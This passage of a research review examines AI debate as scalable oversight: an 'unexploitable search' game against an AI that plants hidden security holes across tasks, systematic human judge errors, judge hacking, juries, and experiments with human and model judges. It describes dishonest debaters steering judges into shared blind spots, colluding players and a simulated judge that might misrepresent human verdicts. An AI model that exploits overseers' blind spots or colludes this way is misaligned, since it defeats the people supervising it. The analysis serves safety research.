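Hilton, Pfau and Irving (2025), in *Unexploitable search*, propose a way to remove this freedom. They use the term "free parameters" for the features of an answer that the reward doesn't determine. An AI with bad goals could use them to write working code that is easy to attack later, or to give sound research advice that never mentions what the researchers have overlooked. No single answer would do much harm, but the AI could make these choices serve the same purpose across thousands of tasks.

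If the AI picked at random among all the equally good answers, it couldn't use its choice for anything. Existing training methods can reward randomness, but finding the most random strategy is usually intractable, and a system that falls short of it may vary the wrong things. For example, it could change the variable names in its programs but leave the same security hole in all of them.

The proposed alternative is a game between Alice and Bob.

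1. Bob sees the task and secretly chooses a test for "evil" outputs.
2. Alice produces an output without knowing the test.
3. If the output passes as not evil, Alice wins.
4. If the test labels it evil, Bob wins only if he can produce an output that scores about as well and that the test doesn't label evil.

Suppose there are 100 acceptable outputs and both players have unlimited computing power. In equilibrium, Bob chooses a test that rejects one of the 100 at random, and Alice also picks her output at random, so he catches her 1% of the time. If she favoured one output, he would reject that one more often. Hilton and colleagues assume that every harmful output has a similar harmless one that scores about as well, for example the same program without the security hole. On that assumption, at least half of Alice's outputs are harmless.

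This equilibrium is the same as the most random strategy, which is intractable. The hope is that the game will be easier to train if Bob can use only tests that fit in a short prompt. Each test would compare the probabilities a language model gives the output with and without the prompt. No short prompt describes an arbitrary renaming of variables, so Alice would gain nothing by randomising the names. The paper leaves open whether the game still works when the players have limited computing power, and acknowledges that Alice and Bob might collude if they shared the same bad goals.

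One commenter objected that the research-advice example isn't a case of equally good answers, because advice that mentions an overlooked problem is better and should score higher. The commenter argued that if people can recognise the problem once it is pointed out, a debate opponent can point it out. An author replied that a convincing explanation may be hard to find even when the harmful answer is easy to find, and that a harmful plan may consist of many steps that each look fine.

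The most serious objection is that the game could make a good system worse. Suppose Alice always writes secure code. Bob can choose a test that labels secure code "evil" and win by producing a similar program with a subtle vulnerability. To avoid losing, Alice has to write insecure code sometimes, perhaps half the time. The commenter saw no way to turn this into a system that almost never does harm.

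The author answered that if nearly all acceptable programs are secure, a random choice among them is nearly always secure. The commenter pointed out that this relies on the fully random strategy that the short prompts were meant to replace. In a later reply, the author wrote that stopping an AI from pursuing the same hidden goal across many tasks seemed feasible, but that making every kind of harmful output rare was a separate problem, and doubted it could be solved for hidden backdoors in code. The concession seems right, because the game rewards Alice for being unpredictable, and she can be unpredictable while still leaving security holes in her code.

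The same commenter preferred to penalise the AI for departing from what a careful person would do next. This directly discourages strange choices, whether or not they follow a pattern. But it needs a steady supply of human demonstrations and may limit the system to human ability. The author didn't want to assume that developers of very capable research systems could accept either constraint. To test the game itself, the author suggested training a model to write code with security holes, then training it on the game and measuring how quickly the rate of holes returns to normal. UK AISI's agenda lists both a formal definition of unexploitable search and experiments of this kind as open problems.

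## What happens when the judge is systematically wrong

The protocols described so far spare the judge from checking every step of an argument, but they don't help when the judge checks a step and gets it wrong. The amount of harm depends on whether the mistake happens by chance or every time.

Suppose one of the caffeine studies has a flaw that 80% of people notice. The other 20% miss it because they were tired or skipped a line, which is random error. If the judge asks eleven people and takes the majority answer, the majority misses the flaw only about 1% of the time. In another study, the students could tell regular coffee from decaf, and only 30% of people see why this matters. A majority of eleven people catches this flaw just 8% of the time, and asking more people makes the result worse because the error is systematic, meaning that people tend to be wrong in the same direction.

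Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to average out during training, so they worry only about systematic ones. *Cognitive Science*, part of AISI's research agenda, lists possible causes, including idiosyncratic prior beliefs, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

### Errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, describes human judgment as a function

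*H* : *X* → Δ*Y*,

where *X* is the set of questions, *Y* is the set of possible answers and Δ*Y* is the set of probability distributions over those answers. *H* takes a question and returns how likely people are to give each answer. For the study with the decaf problem, it returns "flawed" with probability 30% and "not flawed" with probability 70%.

Doubly-efficient debate reproduces whatever the plan *M* outputs, so the verdict is safe only if *M* itself tolerates people's mistakes. *M* can handle random error by repeating the same question many times. To handle systematic error, it would have to include different questions that people don't consistently get wrong. Irving thinks this is a demanding requirement. He would rather start with a plan that is safe when people make no systematic errors, then change the debate so that it tolerates some.

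This requires an assumption about how many errors there are. Irving suggests assuming that *H* is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from a probability distribution μ. Nobody needs to know which questions these are, but if developers do know, they can deal with those errors in other ways. For example, Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block questions on which people are probably biased.

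The Lipschitz condition helps only when the judge's errors are small, whereas Irving's assumption covers judges who are right about nearly everything but may be completely wrong about the rest.

The debate then gives Bob, who is trying to refute Alice, an additional power.

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks every possible question as "keep" or "reject."
2. The rule may reject at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
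3. Whenever the debate puts a rejected question to the judge, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

Suppose Alice's claim is false, and she would win only because the judge is wrong about certain questions, which by assumption make up at most a fraction ε of the total. Bob can reject the answers to exactly those questions and fill in the right ones, so Alice's argument fails. But if her claim is true, Bob can use the same power to replace right answers with wrong ones. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors, wherever Bob puts them.

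For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can change ten answers. He can break a chain of 1,000 steps but can't overturn a majority of 600 studies out of 1,000. Alice can also defend a deductive argument if she has enough independent proofs. If she has 50 separate proofs of 20 steps each, any one of which would be enough, Bob can break only ten, which leaves 40 intact.

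The judge's mistakes also remain wherever Bob doesn't correct them. In this example, a true claim may therefore have to survive twenty wrong answers, ten from Bob and ten from the judge. The rule stops false claims from winning, but many true claims will also lose. It doesn't help an honest Alice when the judge misunderstands her argument.

There are far too many possible questions for Bob to list the ones he rejects. Irving instead saves a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after Bob has read the question under debate but before the debate starts. When a question reaches the judge, Cliff decides whether to reject it and is then reset, so that his answer can't depend on what else he has been asked. Cliff is also tested on random questions from μ to check that he doesn't reject too many. For an ε of 1 in 1,000, this would take several thousand questions, but no person has to answer them because Cliff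 is an AI system.

Cliff has to know in advance where the judge's mistakes might matter, which Irving acknowledges could be very hard. Deciding on rejections during the debate might be easier, but different parts of an argument can raise the same question, and Irving doesn't know how to divide Bob's allowance among those parts. The equilibrium is also less clear when the debaters have limited computing power, because they can then use only sets of questions that they can describe efficiently.

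### The questions debaters steer towards

The analysis above means little until we specify μ, the distribution of questions. Irving describes two candidates: the natural distribution of questions that people normally receive, and the induced distribution of questions that trained debaters put to the judge at the end of their arguments. He warns that the two are "super different" and that debaters might concentrate on strange questions, most of them from the small fraction that people get wrong.

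Suppose the judge is wrong about 1 in 1,000 natural questions, and Alice is defending a false claim. She has 1,000 independent lines of argument, each of which ends in a single question to the judge. The chance that at least one of them ends in a question the judge gets wrong is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Suppose a judge is right 99.9% of the time on ordinary questions, and that errors are independent. The chance that the judge gets at least one line of argument wrong is about 10% with 100 lines and over 99% with 5,000. An opponent who can search for these mistakes may therefore lead the judge to the wrong answer in most debates.

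Alice doesn't need a theory of human psychology to exploit the judge's errors, because training rewards whichever line of argument wins. Winning this way, instead of by being right, is called judge hacking. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar effect in AI agents that do safety research, arguing that optimisation concentrates the agents' mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

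The calculation is only a rough guide. A mistake helps Alice only if it favours her side, and Bob may be able to steer the debate away from it. Real mistakes also come in clusters, since a judge who misunderstands one statistical argument will probably misunderstand others like it. Clustering makes it less likely that Alice can find a mistake to exploit for any particular false claim, but once she finds a cluster, she can use it for many claims.

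Developers can always observe which questions the trained debaters ask the judge, and how often, so they could try to measure the judge's error rate on those questions. They would have to repeat the measurement whenever further training changed what the debaters ask. They would also need to know the right answers to at least a sample of the questions.

People's answers also depend on more than the question. RogerDearnaley, who commented on Irving's post, called for a much more complex theory of human error. People make more mistakes when they are ill, rushed or stressed, and many of those mistakes are close to random, but manipulation can produce very predictable ones. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) lists biased and context-sensitive judgment as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision. Wording alone can matter. In *AI Safety via Debate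 is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, rhetorical tricks moved human verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Irving's model can allow for this by treating each wording as a separate question, but Alice then has many more questions to search through.

### Setting the error rate

Wei Dai, another commenter, asked how anyone could choose ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check people's answers against. Irving replied that people can sometimes answer more accurately with more expertise and time. Developers who know μ could then compare ordinary judges' answers with those of a well-resourced team. This would reveal some mistakes, but not those both groups make.

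Irving's other suggestion was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its intended tasks, then lower it a little. He admitted this "isn't amazing." It finds the highest error rate the system can tolerate while still making progress, but people's actual error rate may be higher.

Wei Dai also asked which true claims have arguments that survive an ε-fraction of errors, and offered a pessimistic analogy. In it, an oracle can determine whether any given computer program will eventually stop or run forever, which no algorithm can do for every program. The debate is about one program, and μ is the uniform distribution over programs. The programs relevant to this one are a tiny fraction of the total, so Bob can reject them all and substitute his own answers. Alice then learns nothing useful from the oracle and can win only if she can prove the answer without it. The analogy assumes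 that Bob chooses what to reject after seeing the question, as he does in the version with Cliff.

Irving's reply didn't address the analogy, and human judgment seems to have the same problem. Suppose μ weights ten million questions equally and ε is 1 in 1,000, so Bob can reject 10,000 questions. If 5,000 questions cover everything that could be said about whether a bridge is safe, he can reject all of them.

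Developers could prevent this by defining μ separately for each debate, so that it covers only the questions that debate might raise. Bob could then change just five answers out of 5,000, and good arguments would survive. But people would have to be right about 99.9% of the questions in every debate, including debates on subjects they misunderstand, which is hard to believe. The assumption about people is believable with a broad μ, but Bob can then defeat almost any argument. Irving acknowledges that his protocol is misleading until someone specifies μ, and I see no choice of μ in the discussion that avoids both problems.

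### What a safety case has to assume about people

The safety case outline by Buhl and colleagues has the same problem. One of its key assumptions is "good human input," meaning that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions being debated.

Developers can't compare the system's answers with the truth directly, so the safety case uses a hypothetical exhaustive procedure as an intermediate step. This procedure produces every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each line of debate. Developers would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as the procedure, and that the procedure's answers are mostly true. The proofs about debate protocols help with the first claim, but the second depends largely on the judges.

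Most of the verdicts would come from an AI model that simulates human judges, so developers would need to limit both people's systematic errors about the world and the model's systematic errors about people. To find people's errors, they could run trial debates. In mathematics, they could compare the verdicts with known answers, though people who judge mathematics well may not judge other subjects well. Where no answers are known, they could look for familiar biases but could miss ones nobody has thought of. It is also unclear how low the error rate has to be. The main worry about the simulated judge is that it might deliberately misrepresent what people would say, perhaps in collusion with the system it is judging.

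The plan to debate each finished research paper several times protects less against systematic error than it seems to. If a false paper has a 10% chance of passing each debate only because of random error, it has a one in ten billion chance of passing ten independent debates. If it instead exploits a blind spot in the judge and has a 95% chance of passing each debate, it has about a 60% chance of passing all ten.

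More thorough training doesn't solve the problem either. The safety case calls for evidence that the debaters haven't been avoiding high-reward strategies. Buhl and colleagues point out that such evidence is much more useful when developers trust the reward. If the reward is bad, more exploration may not lead to better outcomes, because a debater that tries everything will also find the judge's blind spots.

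Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case. They restrict this input to questions about AI research that involve no value judgments, since they expect less bias there, though they still expect reasoning failures. Because nobody can tell where the remaining errors are, they assume each one does as much harm as possible. But they also mention the possibility that people are less likely to miss the most severe errors, in which case the remaining ones would be inconsequential.

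### Juries

If different people make different mistakes, a group of judges may do better than one. In the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist on AISI's alignment team, proposed "debate-by-jury," in which several people judge each debate.

The theory of such juries goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Suppose an odd number *N* of jurors vote independently on a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability *p*. The majority is then right with probability

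*P* = Σ C(*N*, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(*N*−*k*), summed over *k* from (*N* + 1)/2 to *N*,

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* jurors out of *N*. The formula adds up the probabilities of every outcome in which more than half of the jurors are right.

| Each juror is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 101 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 73% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 27% | 2% |

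*Revisiting the Age of Enlightenment from a Collective Decision Making Systems Perspective* (2009) calls the lower row the "dark side" of Condorcet's theorem. When most people are wrong about a question, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong.

The same jurors can be in both rows. Suppose each juror is right 60% of the time on nine tenths of all questions, but only 40% of the time on the rest, where the jurors share a blind spot. On a random question, one juror is right 58% of the time and a jury of nine is right 69% of the time, so the jury would do better on an ordinary test. But a dishonest debater who steers every debate into the blind spot wins 73% of the time against the jury, compared with 60% against a single juror. Voudouris warns that combining the votes of jurors who share biases can increase error instead of reducing it.

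If the designer knew which questions belonged to the blind spot, they could reverse the jury's verdicts on those questions and be right 73% of the time. As in Irving's model, the damage comes from errors whose locations are unknown.

Juries can be a very good defence against a debater who searches for mistakes, provided that the jurors' errors are independent. If three jurors are each wrong on 1 in 1,000 questions, and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be wrong on only 3 questions in a million. The chance that at least one of Alice's 1,000 lines of argument ends in a question that is judged wrongly then falls from 63% with one juror to 0.3% with three.

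Now suppose that a tenth of each juror's mistakes are ones that every juror makes. The majority is then wrong about at least 1 question in 10,000, however many jurors there are. Alice's chance goes back up to about 10%, and if she can find 10,000 lines of argument, it is about 63% again. Adding jurors can't lower these chances much further, but a more capable Alice can keep raising them.

The choice of jurors therefore matters a great deal. *More, better or different?* (2024) discusses a theorem by Hoeffding about juries whose members differ in ability. If three jurors are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time. If two are always right and the third is right only 10% of the time, the average is still 70%, but the majority is always right. Similarly, three jurors whose blind spots each cover a different tenth of all questions never produce a wrong majority, but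 if their blind spots cover the same tenth, the majority is no more accurate than a single juror.

*Accord* (2026), which describes a blockchain system for settling disputes by jury, lists several reasons why jurors' errors might overlap, such as shared sources of information, common misinformation and professional biases. Debate adds another reason, because all the jurors read the same transcript. A misleading argument therefore reaches all of them, and the debaters can learn to write arguments that mislead most people in the same way. Replacing people with copies of an AI model may make the overlap worse, because shared weights and training data can make AI outputs more correlated than human ones (*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*).

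The most detailed work on the subject is *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026), by Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata. As Carro and colleagues summarise it, the paper shows that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win and argues that diverse juries might reduce this risk. It leaves open how to weigh confident jurors' votes, how diverse a jury has to be, whether jurors should discuss the case, and whether people and AI systems should serve on the same jury.

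Giving more weight to confident jurors helps if people are less sure of themselves when they are wrong, but it would also give more influence to false beliefs that people hold with great confidence. Discussion lets a juror who has spotted a flaw explain it to the others, but it also makes the jurors' opinions more alike. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion among AI judges helped only when the judges were diverse. Using nine jurors per debate instead of one judge also means that the same amount of human work produces a ninth as many verdicts for training. AISI raises a similar question about giving each rater more time, which may improve the judgments but leaves fewer of them.

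Voudouris, Witte and Akata also argue that a jury should be judged by its accuracy in the worst case, on the claims that a debater could steer it towards, rather than by its average accuracy. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't measure this, because the experimenters assigned the statements that the debaters argued for. To find a jury's worst case, experimenters would have to let debaters choose their own claims and reward them for finding the mistakes that most jurors share.

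## Whether debate corrects a judge's confident false beliefs

Juries and Irving's protocol limit the damage from a judge's mistakes. Ideally, the debate itself would correct them, but whether it can do so depends partly on why the judge is wrong. One good argument may be enough for a judge who has never thought about the question, but a judge who is sure of the wrong answer has to give up that belief first.

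Suppose two judges hear the same debate, and each rules for the answer they find likelier afterward. The arguments favor the true answer by a factor of three. The first judge gave the false answer a 55% chance before the debate and gives it 29% after, so they rule for the true answer. The second judge goes from 95% to 86% and still rules for the false one. Both judges changed their odds by the same factor, and neither reasoned badly, but training on the second judge's ruling rewards the debater who argued for the false answer.

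Two more equally strong debates would bring the second judge down to 41%, provided that the judge weighs the arguments fairly. People often don't, because they tend to favour information that fits what they already believe (confirmation bias). If that bias reduced each debate's effect on the odds from a factor of three to 1.2, the judge would still assign the false answer a 92% probability after all three debates. Confident judges may therefore keep their verdicts because they are biased or because they need more evidence, and a researcher who only counts verdicts can't tell which.

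### Judges who don't know much

Carro and colleagues tested debate on ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about, such as quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. Each participant first chose between a true and a false general statement, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two more specific statements. In the supersonic flight example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will tend to pick the false one.

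Participants then read a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the specific statements, and answered again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. Of the 92 people in the main debate condition, 41.3% were right before the debate and 57.6% were right after it. Of the 54 who had been wrong, 19 switched to the right answer, while 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one.

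The pattern was very different in consultancy, where people who had been right were about as likely to switch answers (18 of 41) as people who had been wrong (16 of 39). Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. The debate group's accuracy had started ten points lower than the consultancy group's, so it finished only about nine points higher, a gap that could easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

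The 16-point gain is probably an overestimate. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and answered again before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people in one group, and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 in the other. Neither gain was significant alone. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose about ten points, from 48.5% to 58.6%.

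People who began with the false general belief also improved, but not enough to be reliable. In the main debate condition, their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Across all three groups, 40 of the 143 such people were right before the debate and 63 were right afterwards, a substantial improvement but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

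A person might also accept the right answer to one question but keep the belief that led to the mistake. To test this, Carro and colleagues gave 89 other people a debate on one question and then asked them a related one. For instance, someone who had read about American aviation policy might be asked whether an aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial or a test flight. Accuracy on these new questions was 58.4% (95% confidence interval 49% to 67%), compared with 50.6% on the original questions before the debate. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is unclear whether the debates changed anyone's wider beliefs.

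The highest accuracy came from combining judges. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and weighted each person's vote by their confidence. These groups were right 45.8% of the time before the debate and 65.3% afterwards. The votes came from the same people as the earlier results, so they aren't independent evidence that debate works. Groups in which most members held the false general belief reached only 44.4%. When people discussed the debate with one another, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after), but their confidence rose by about five points.

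These results mostly concern judges who knew little about the topic. Carro and colleagues chose unfamiliar topics so that people's beliefs would be weak, and average confidence before the main debates was 58 out of 100. Judges with lower initial confidence gained about four points more than those with higher confidence. This fits the idea that confident beliefs are harder to change, but the difference was far from statistically significant.

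### Judges who are sure

People have much stronger views about COVID-19. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against the scientific literature, such as "Pregnant women with coronavirus are at an increased risk of severe illness." Copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, and the judge could question them after each one.

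Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups, from 64.2% to 71.1% among mainstream judges and from 62.0% to 69.0% among sceptics. Consultancy lowered accuracy from 63.4% to 56.0% among mainstream judges but raised it from 59.3% to 64.3% among sceptics. Debate's advantage over consultancy was large for mainstream judges but not statistically significant for sceptics.

The sceptics started at 62% accuracy, so their outlook didn't make them wrong about most of these claims. For example, someone who distrusts masks can easily accept the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. The comparison between the two groups is therefore weak evidence about whether debate can correct a false belief.

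A more useful comparison uses each judge's confidence in their first answer to the particular claim.

| Confidence in first answer | Wrong answers corrected: debate | Wrong answers corrected: consultancy | Right answers lost: debate | Right answers lost: consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 61.5% | 53.6% | 11.8% | 40.7% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 50.0% | 46.5% | 20.2% | 35.6% |
| Strong (70–100) | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

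Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning right answers. At every level of confidence, they abandoned far fewer than judges in consultancy did. Debate had no clear advantage at correcting wrong answers, and among confident judges it corrected a smaller share than consultancy did, although that difference could be due to chance. After debate, confident judges still held two thirds of their wrong answers. This is the most direct evidence about confident false beliefs in any of these experiments, but it comes from one subgroup of one study.

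Having an opponent seems to make judges less likely to give up false beliefs as well as true ones. When a judge was wrong and a lone consultant argued for the truth, the judge switched 75% of the time. When a judge was right and the consultant argued for the false answer, the judge switched 51% of the time. In a debate, the judge hears a case for both answers, including the one they already hold. Developers would correct more mistakes by leaving out the opponent if they could ensure that the consultant argued for the truth, but they would have to know the answer already and wouldn't need a judge.

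Debate also made judges' confidence more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a judge gives a claim and the truth, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. The score can capture progress that leaves the verdict unchanged, as with the judge who moved from 95% to 86%. About 59% of judgments moved towards the truth in debate, compared with about 49% in consultancy.

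The comparison with consultancy has a serious flaw. All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of debate's advantage may come from using these more careful and experienced judges. Their accuracy before each debate was only slightly higher than in the consultancy sessions, but careful people may also be better at changing their minds for good reasons.

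### Judges who know what the AI thinks

A judge can also get a strong belief from the AI system being examined. Suppose a developer asks a reviewer whether a very capable system is safe. The reviewer can guess that the system would say yes, and may know that it is usually right about other things. That could bias the reviewer toward believing it is safe before the debate starts.

*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on judges in this position, who knew that an AI was right "most of the time, but not all of the time." In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, with help from a chatbot. The chatbot got exactly one of the four wrong. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both possible answers, which resembles a one-round debate without rebuttals.

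The arguments made no significant difference overall. People who read them were 73% accurate and those who didn't were 69% accurate, while accepting all the chatbot's original answers would have given 75%. On questions where the chatbot was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. But the researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and a related test they had planned found no effect, so the result justifies another experiment but doesn't establish that the arguments help. In 20 of the 72 conversations where people correctly answered a question the chatbot had originally got wrong, they did so only because the chatbot changed its answer.

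The second experiment gave people much more opportunity to check GPT-4's answers. Each of 106 paid freelancers worked through 48 questions, reading GPT-4's answer and reasoning and then searching the internet for about 20 minutes per question. They became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a group that earned a $15 bonus for each right answer. Half of all participants also received a list of questions to look into, written by GPT-4, but they did no better than the rest (73% and 74% correct). GPT-4 itself was right 75% of the time, so participants did no better than if they had accepted all its answers without research.

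The researchers suspect that people became more confident whenever they confirmed any part of the AI's reasoning. If an answer rests on five true facts and one bad inference, a person may run five searches that support the answer without ever checking the inference. Debate is supposed to help with this, because an opponent can point out the bad inference. Neither experiment included such an opponent, and the published version of *Confirmation bias* says that its negative results apply only to the simple methods tested.

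The same work also reexamines a 2022 experiment in which Bowman and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people were less likely to be right if they continued the conversation beyond one exchange. Their advantage may have come from answering themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

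A person who answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, without anyone evaluating an argument. Suppose the person knows the answers to 20% of the questions and would guess on the rest, while the model is right 70% of the time on every kind of question. Together they score 20% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%. The advantage disappears once the model knows everything the person knows. Experiments on debate also have to rule out this effect, so Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues recorded each judge's answer before the debate started.

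### Language models told what to believe

It is easier to instruct a language model to hold a particular false belief than to find people who hold it. Carro and colleagues gave AI judges either a true or a false general belief. With the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 judged 13.1% of the debated statements correctly before the debate and 8.1% afterwards. Its accuracy on related questions fell from 14.7% to 5.6%. With the true belief, its accuracy rose on both. Debate thus pushed this judge further towards the belief it had been given, though the changes on the debated statements were small enough to be due to chance.

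Among the other models, GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell when it had the false belief, from 16.7% to 5.6%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. GPT-4o also improved, and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed. Even the best of these judges gave the wrong answer about four times out of five.

These models probably did not hold the false beliefs they were given. Without those beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before any debate, so it evidently knew most of the relevant facts. The instructions told the judges to answer from an assigned point of view, but also to revise it if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that kept the wrong answer may have been persuaded by bad arguments, or it may have been playing its assigned role. Carro and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and suggest that debate helps more when it supplies information a judge lacks than when the judge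 has to revise a belief.

Discussion among several AI judges could make matters worse. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority. Those who were right gave in more often (25.8% of the time) than those who were wrong (17.7%), even though the judges who were right had reported more confidence. The pattern reversed in groups that mixed models and personas. Seven-member mixed groups improved from 58.3% to 64.3% during the discussion, while groups of seven copies of the same model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%.

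Rahman and colleagues tried a more detailed version of the same idea by giving GPT-4o each human judge's age, politics, religion and other characteristics, along with their answers to thirteen questions about COVID-19. These imitation judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew whom they were trying to persuade, compared with 70.1% for the people themselves. But they gave the same verdict as the person they imitated only 66% of the time, while GPT-4o without a description did so 68% of the time. The descriptions made the model a better judge without making its verdicts more like the person's, so its accuracy is weak evidence about whether debate would correct that person's beliefs.

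### Persuasive style

People without any prior belief can still be swayed by how an argument sounds. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* describes an experiment with four detective stories. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to stick to the facts of the story. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches with one of four techniques: anchoring the reader on an early piece of information, adding length, using logical fallacies, or adding jargon. They rewrote the true side as often as the false side to separate the effect of the technique from the strength of the case.

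Each of 369 people judged one debate. Overall, judgments shifted 8.6 percentage points towards the side using a technique (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it used a technique and 50% of the time when its opponent did. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for added length, but none was significant on its own, because only about 80 people saw each one.

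The experiment left out debate's main defence, which is that an opponent can respond to manipulation. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent rebutted the original argument and nobody pointed out the fallacy or translated the jargon. An opponent who had seen the rewritten speeches might have cancelled some of the effect. Noticing the manipulation may also help. The 88 people who correctly identified the side using a technique voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But they identified it after giving their verdict, and some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

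Speaking order seemed to matter even more than style. Judges picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second. The experiment can't show that order was the cause, because the culprit's accuser spoke first in every version of two stories and second in every version of the other two. The stories in which that accuser spoke first may have been easier to solve. Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by having the debaters write at the same time and showing each debate in both orders.

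### The average case and the worst case

Debate can help judges on average and still leave them vulnerable to a debater that chooses the false claims they are most likely to believe. Suppose nine false claims each persuade 35% of judges, and a tenth persuades 90%. If experimenters assign the claims at random, the judges are right 59.5% of the time, about as often as the people who read debates in Carro and colleagues' experiment. If the debater picks the tenth claim every time, the judges are right 10% of the time. If all ten claims each persuaded 40.5% of judges, the average would be the same, but the debater would gain nothing by choosing.

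The researchers chose the claims and used existing models that were not trained against these judges, so the experiments provide only an average, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

The detective-story experiment did include a small search for weaknesses. The researchers tested each rewritten debate on six language models and generated a new version unless at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. Even this brief search, which used models in place of people, produced speeches that shifted human verdicts. Training would be a far longer search, and the reward would come from the judge itself. But the opponent would be learning too, so a trained liar wouldn't necessarily win more often.

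Keeping only confident verdicts can improve accuracy, but training debaters on those verdicts could also undermine the improvement. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments that people made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 75.0%, although this discarded nearly three quarters of the judgments. If developers trained only on such verdicts, debaters would earn rewards only by making judges feel sure, and a lone consultant had already raised people's confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate.

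A debater that can choose its claims could learn which false ones people firmly believe and argue for those in most of its debates. In the COVID-19 experiment, the false side kept two thirds of the confident judges who already agreed with it, even though it had no training and did not choose the topic.

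## Language models as stand-ins for the human judge

The experiments with human judges in the previous section produced a few hundred verdicts each, but training needs far more. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, each session took about 11 minutes. At that pace, one person working full-time would need about 90 years to judge a million debates. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained only a fairly small model to debate questions about short stories, but still needed about 20,000 verdicts. These would have taken one person nearly two years at the same pace, so the researchers used a model as the judge.

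Developers can train a model on human verdicts, ask a general-purpose model for its own verdict, or tell such a model to answer as a particular kind of person. What counts as "correct" depends on which they choose.

### Predicting what people would rule

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training a model on human verdicts to judge debates. They assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one, so the model could be less capable than the debaters and learn from less data. Developers could measure how well the model predicts human verdicts by showing the same debates to the model and to people.

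Let *h* be the share of people who would rule for Alice after reading a certain debate. The model states a probability *q* that a person will rule for her, and training penalises it by the squared distance between *q* and the actual verdict, counted as 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. The average penalty is

*h*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *h*)*q*²,

which is smallest when *q* = *h*. A perfectly trained judge therefore reports the share of people who would rule for Alice. The formula doesn't mention whether Alice is right.

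Suppose Alice and Bob debate the caffeine study in which students could tell regular coffee from decaf. Alice says the study is sound, and Bob correctly says it is flawed. After hearing both, 70% of people side with Alice. A model that perfectly predicts human judgments gives her a 0.7 probability of winning, so she receives a higher reward than Bob for defending the wrong answer. If developers instead reward only the side with the higher predicted probability, Alice wins every time, even though only 70% of people side with her.

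Training would also penalise a judge model that noticed the flaw and gave Alice a probability of 0. Its average penalty would be 0.70, compared with 0.21 for the perfect predictor. Developers who checked it against human verdicts would find that it matched only 30% of them and might well discard it.

### Errors that prediction adds

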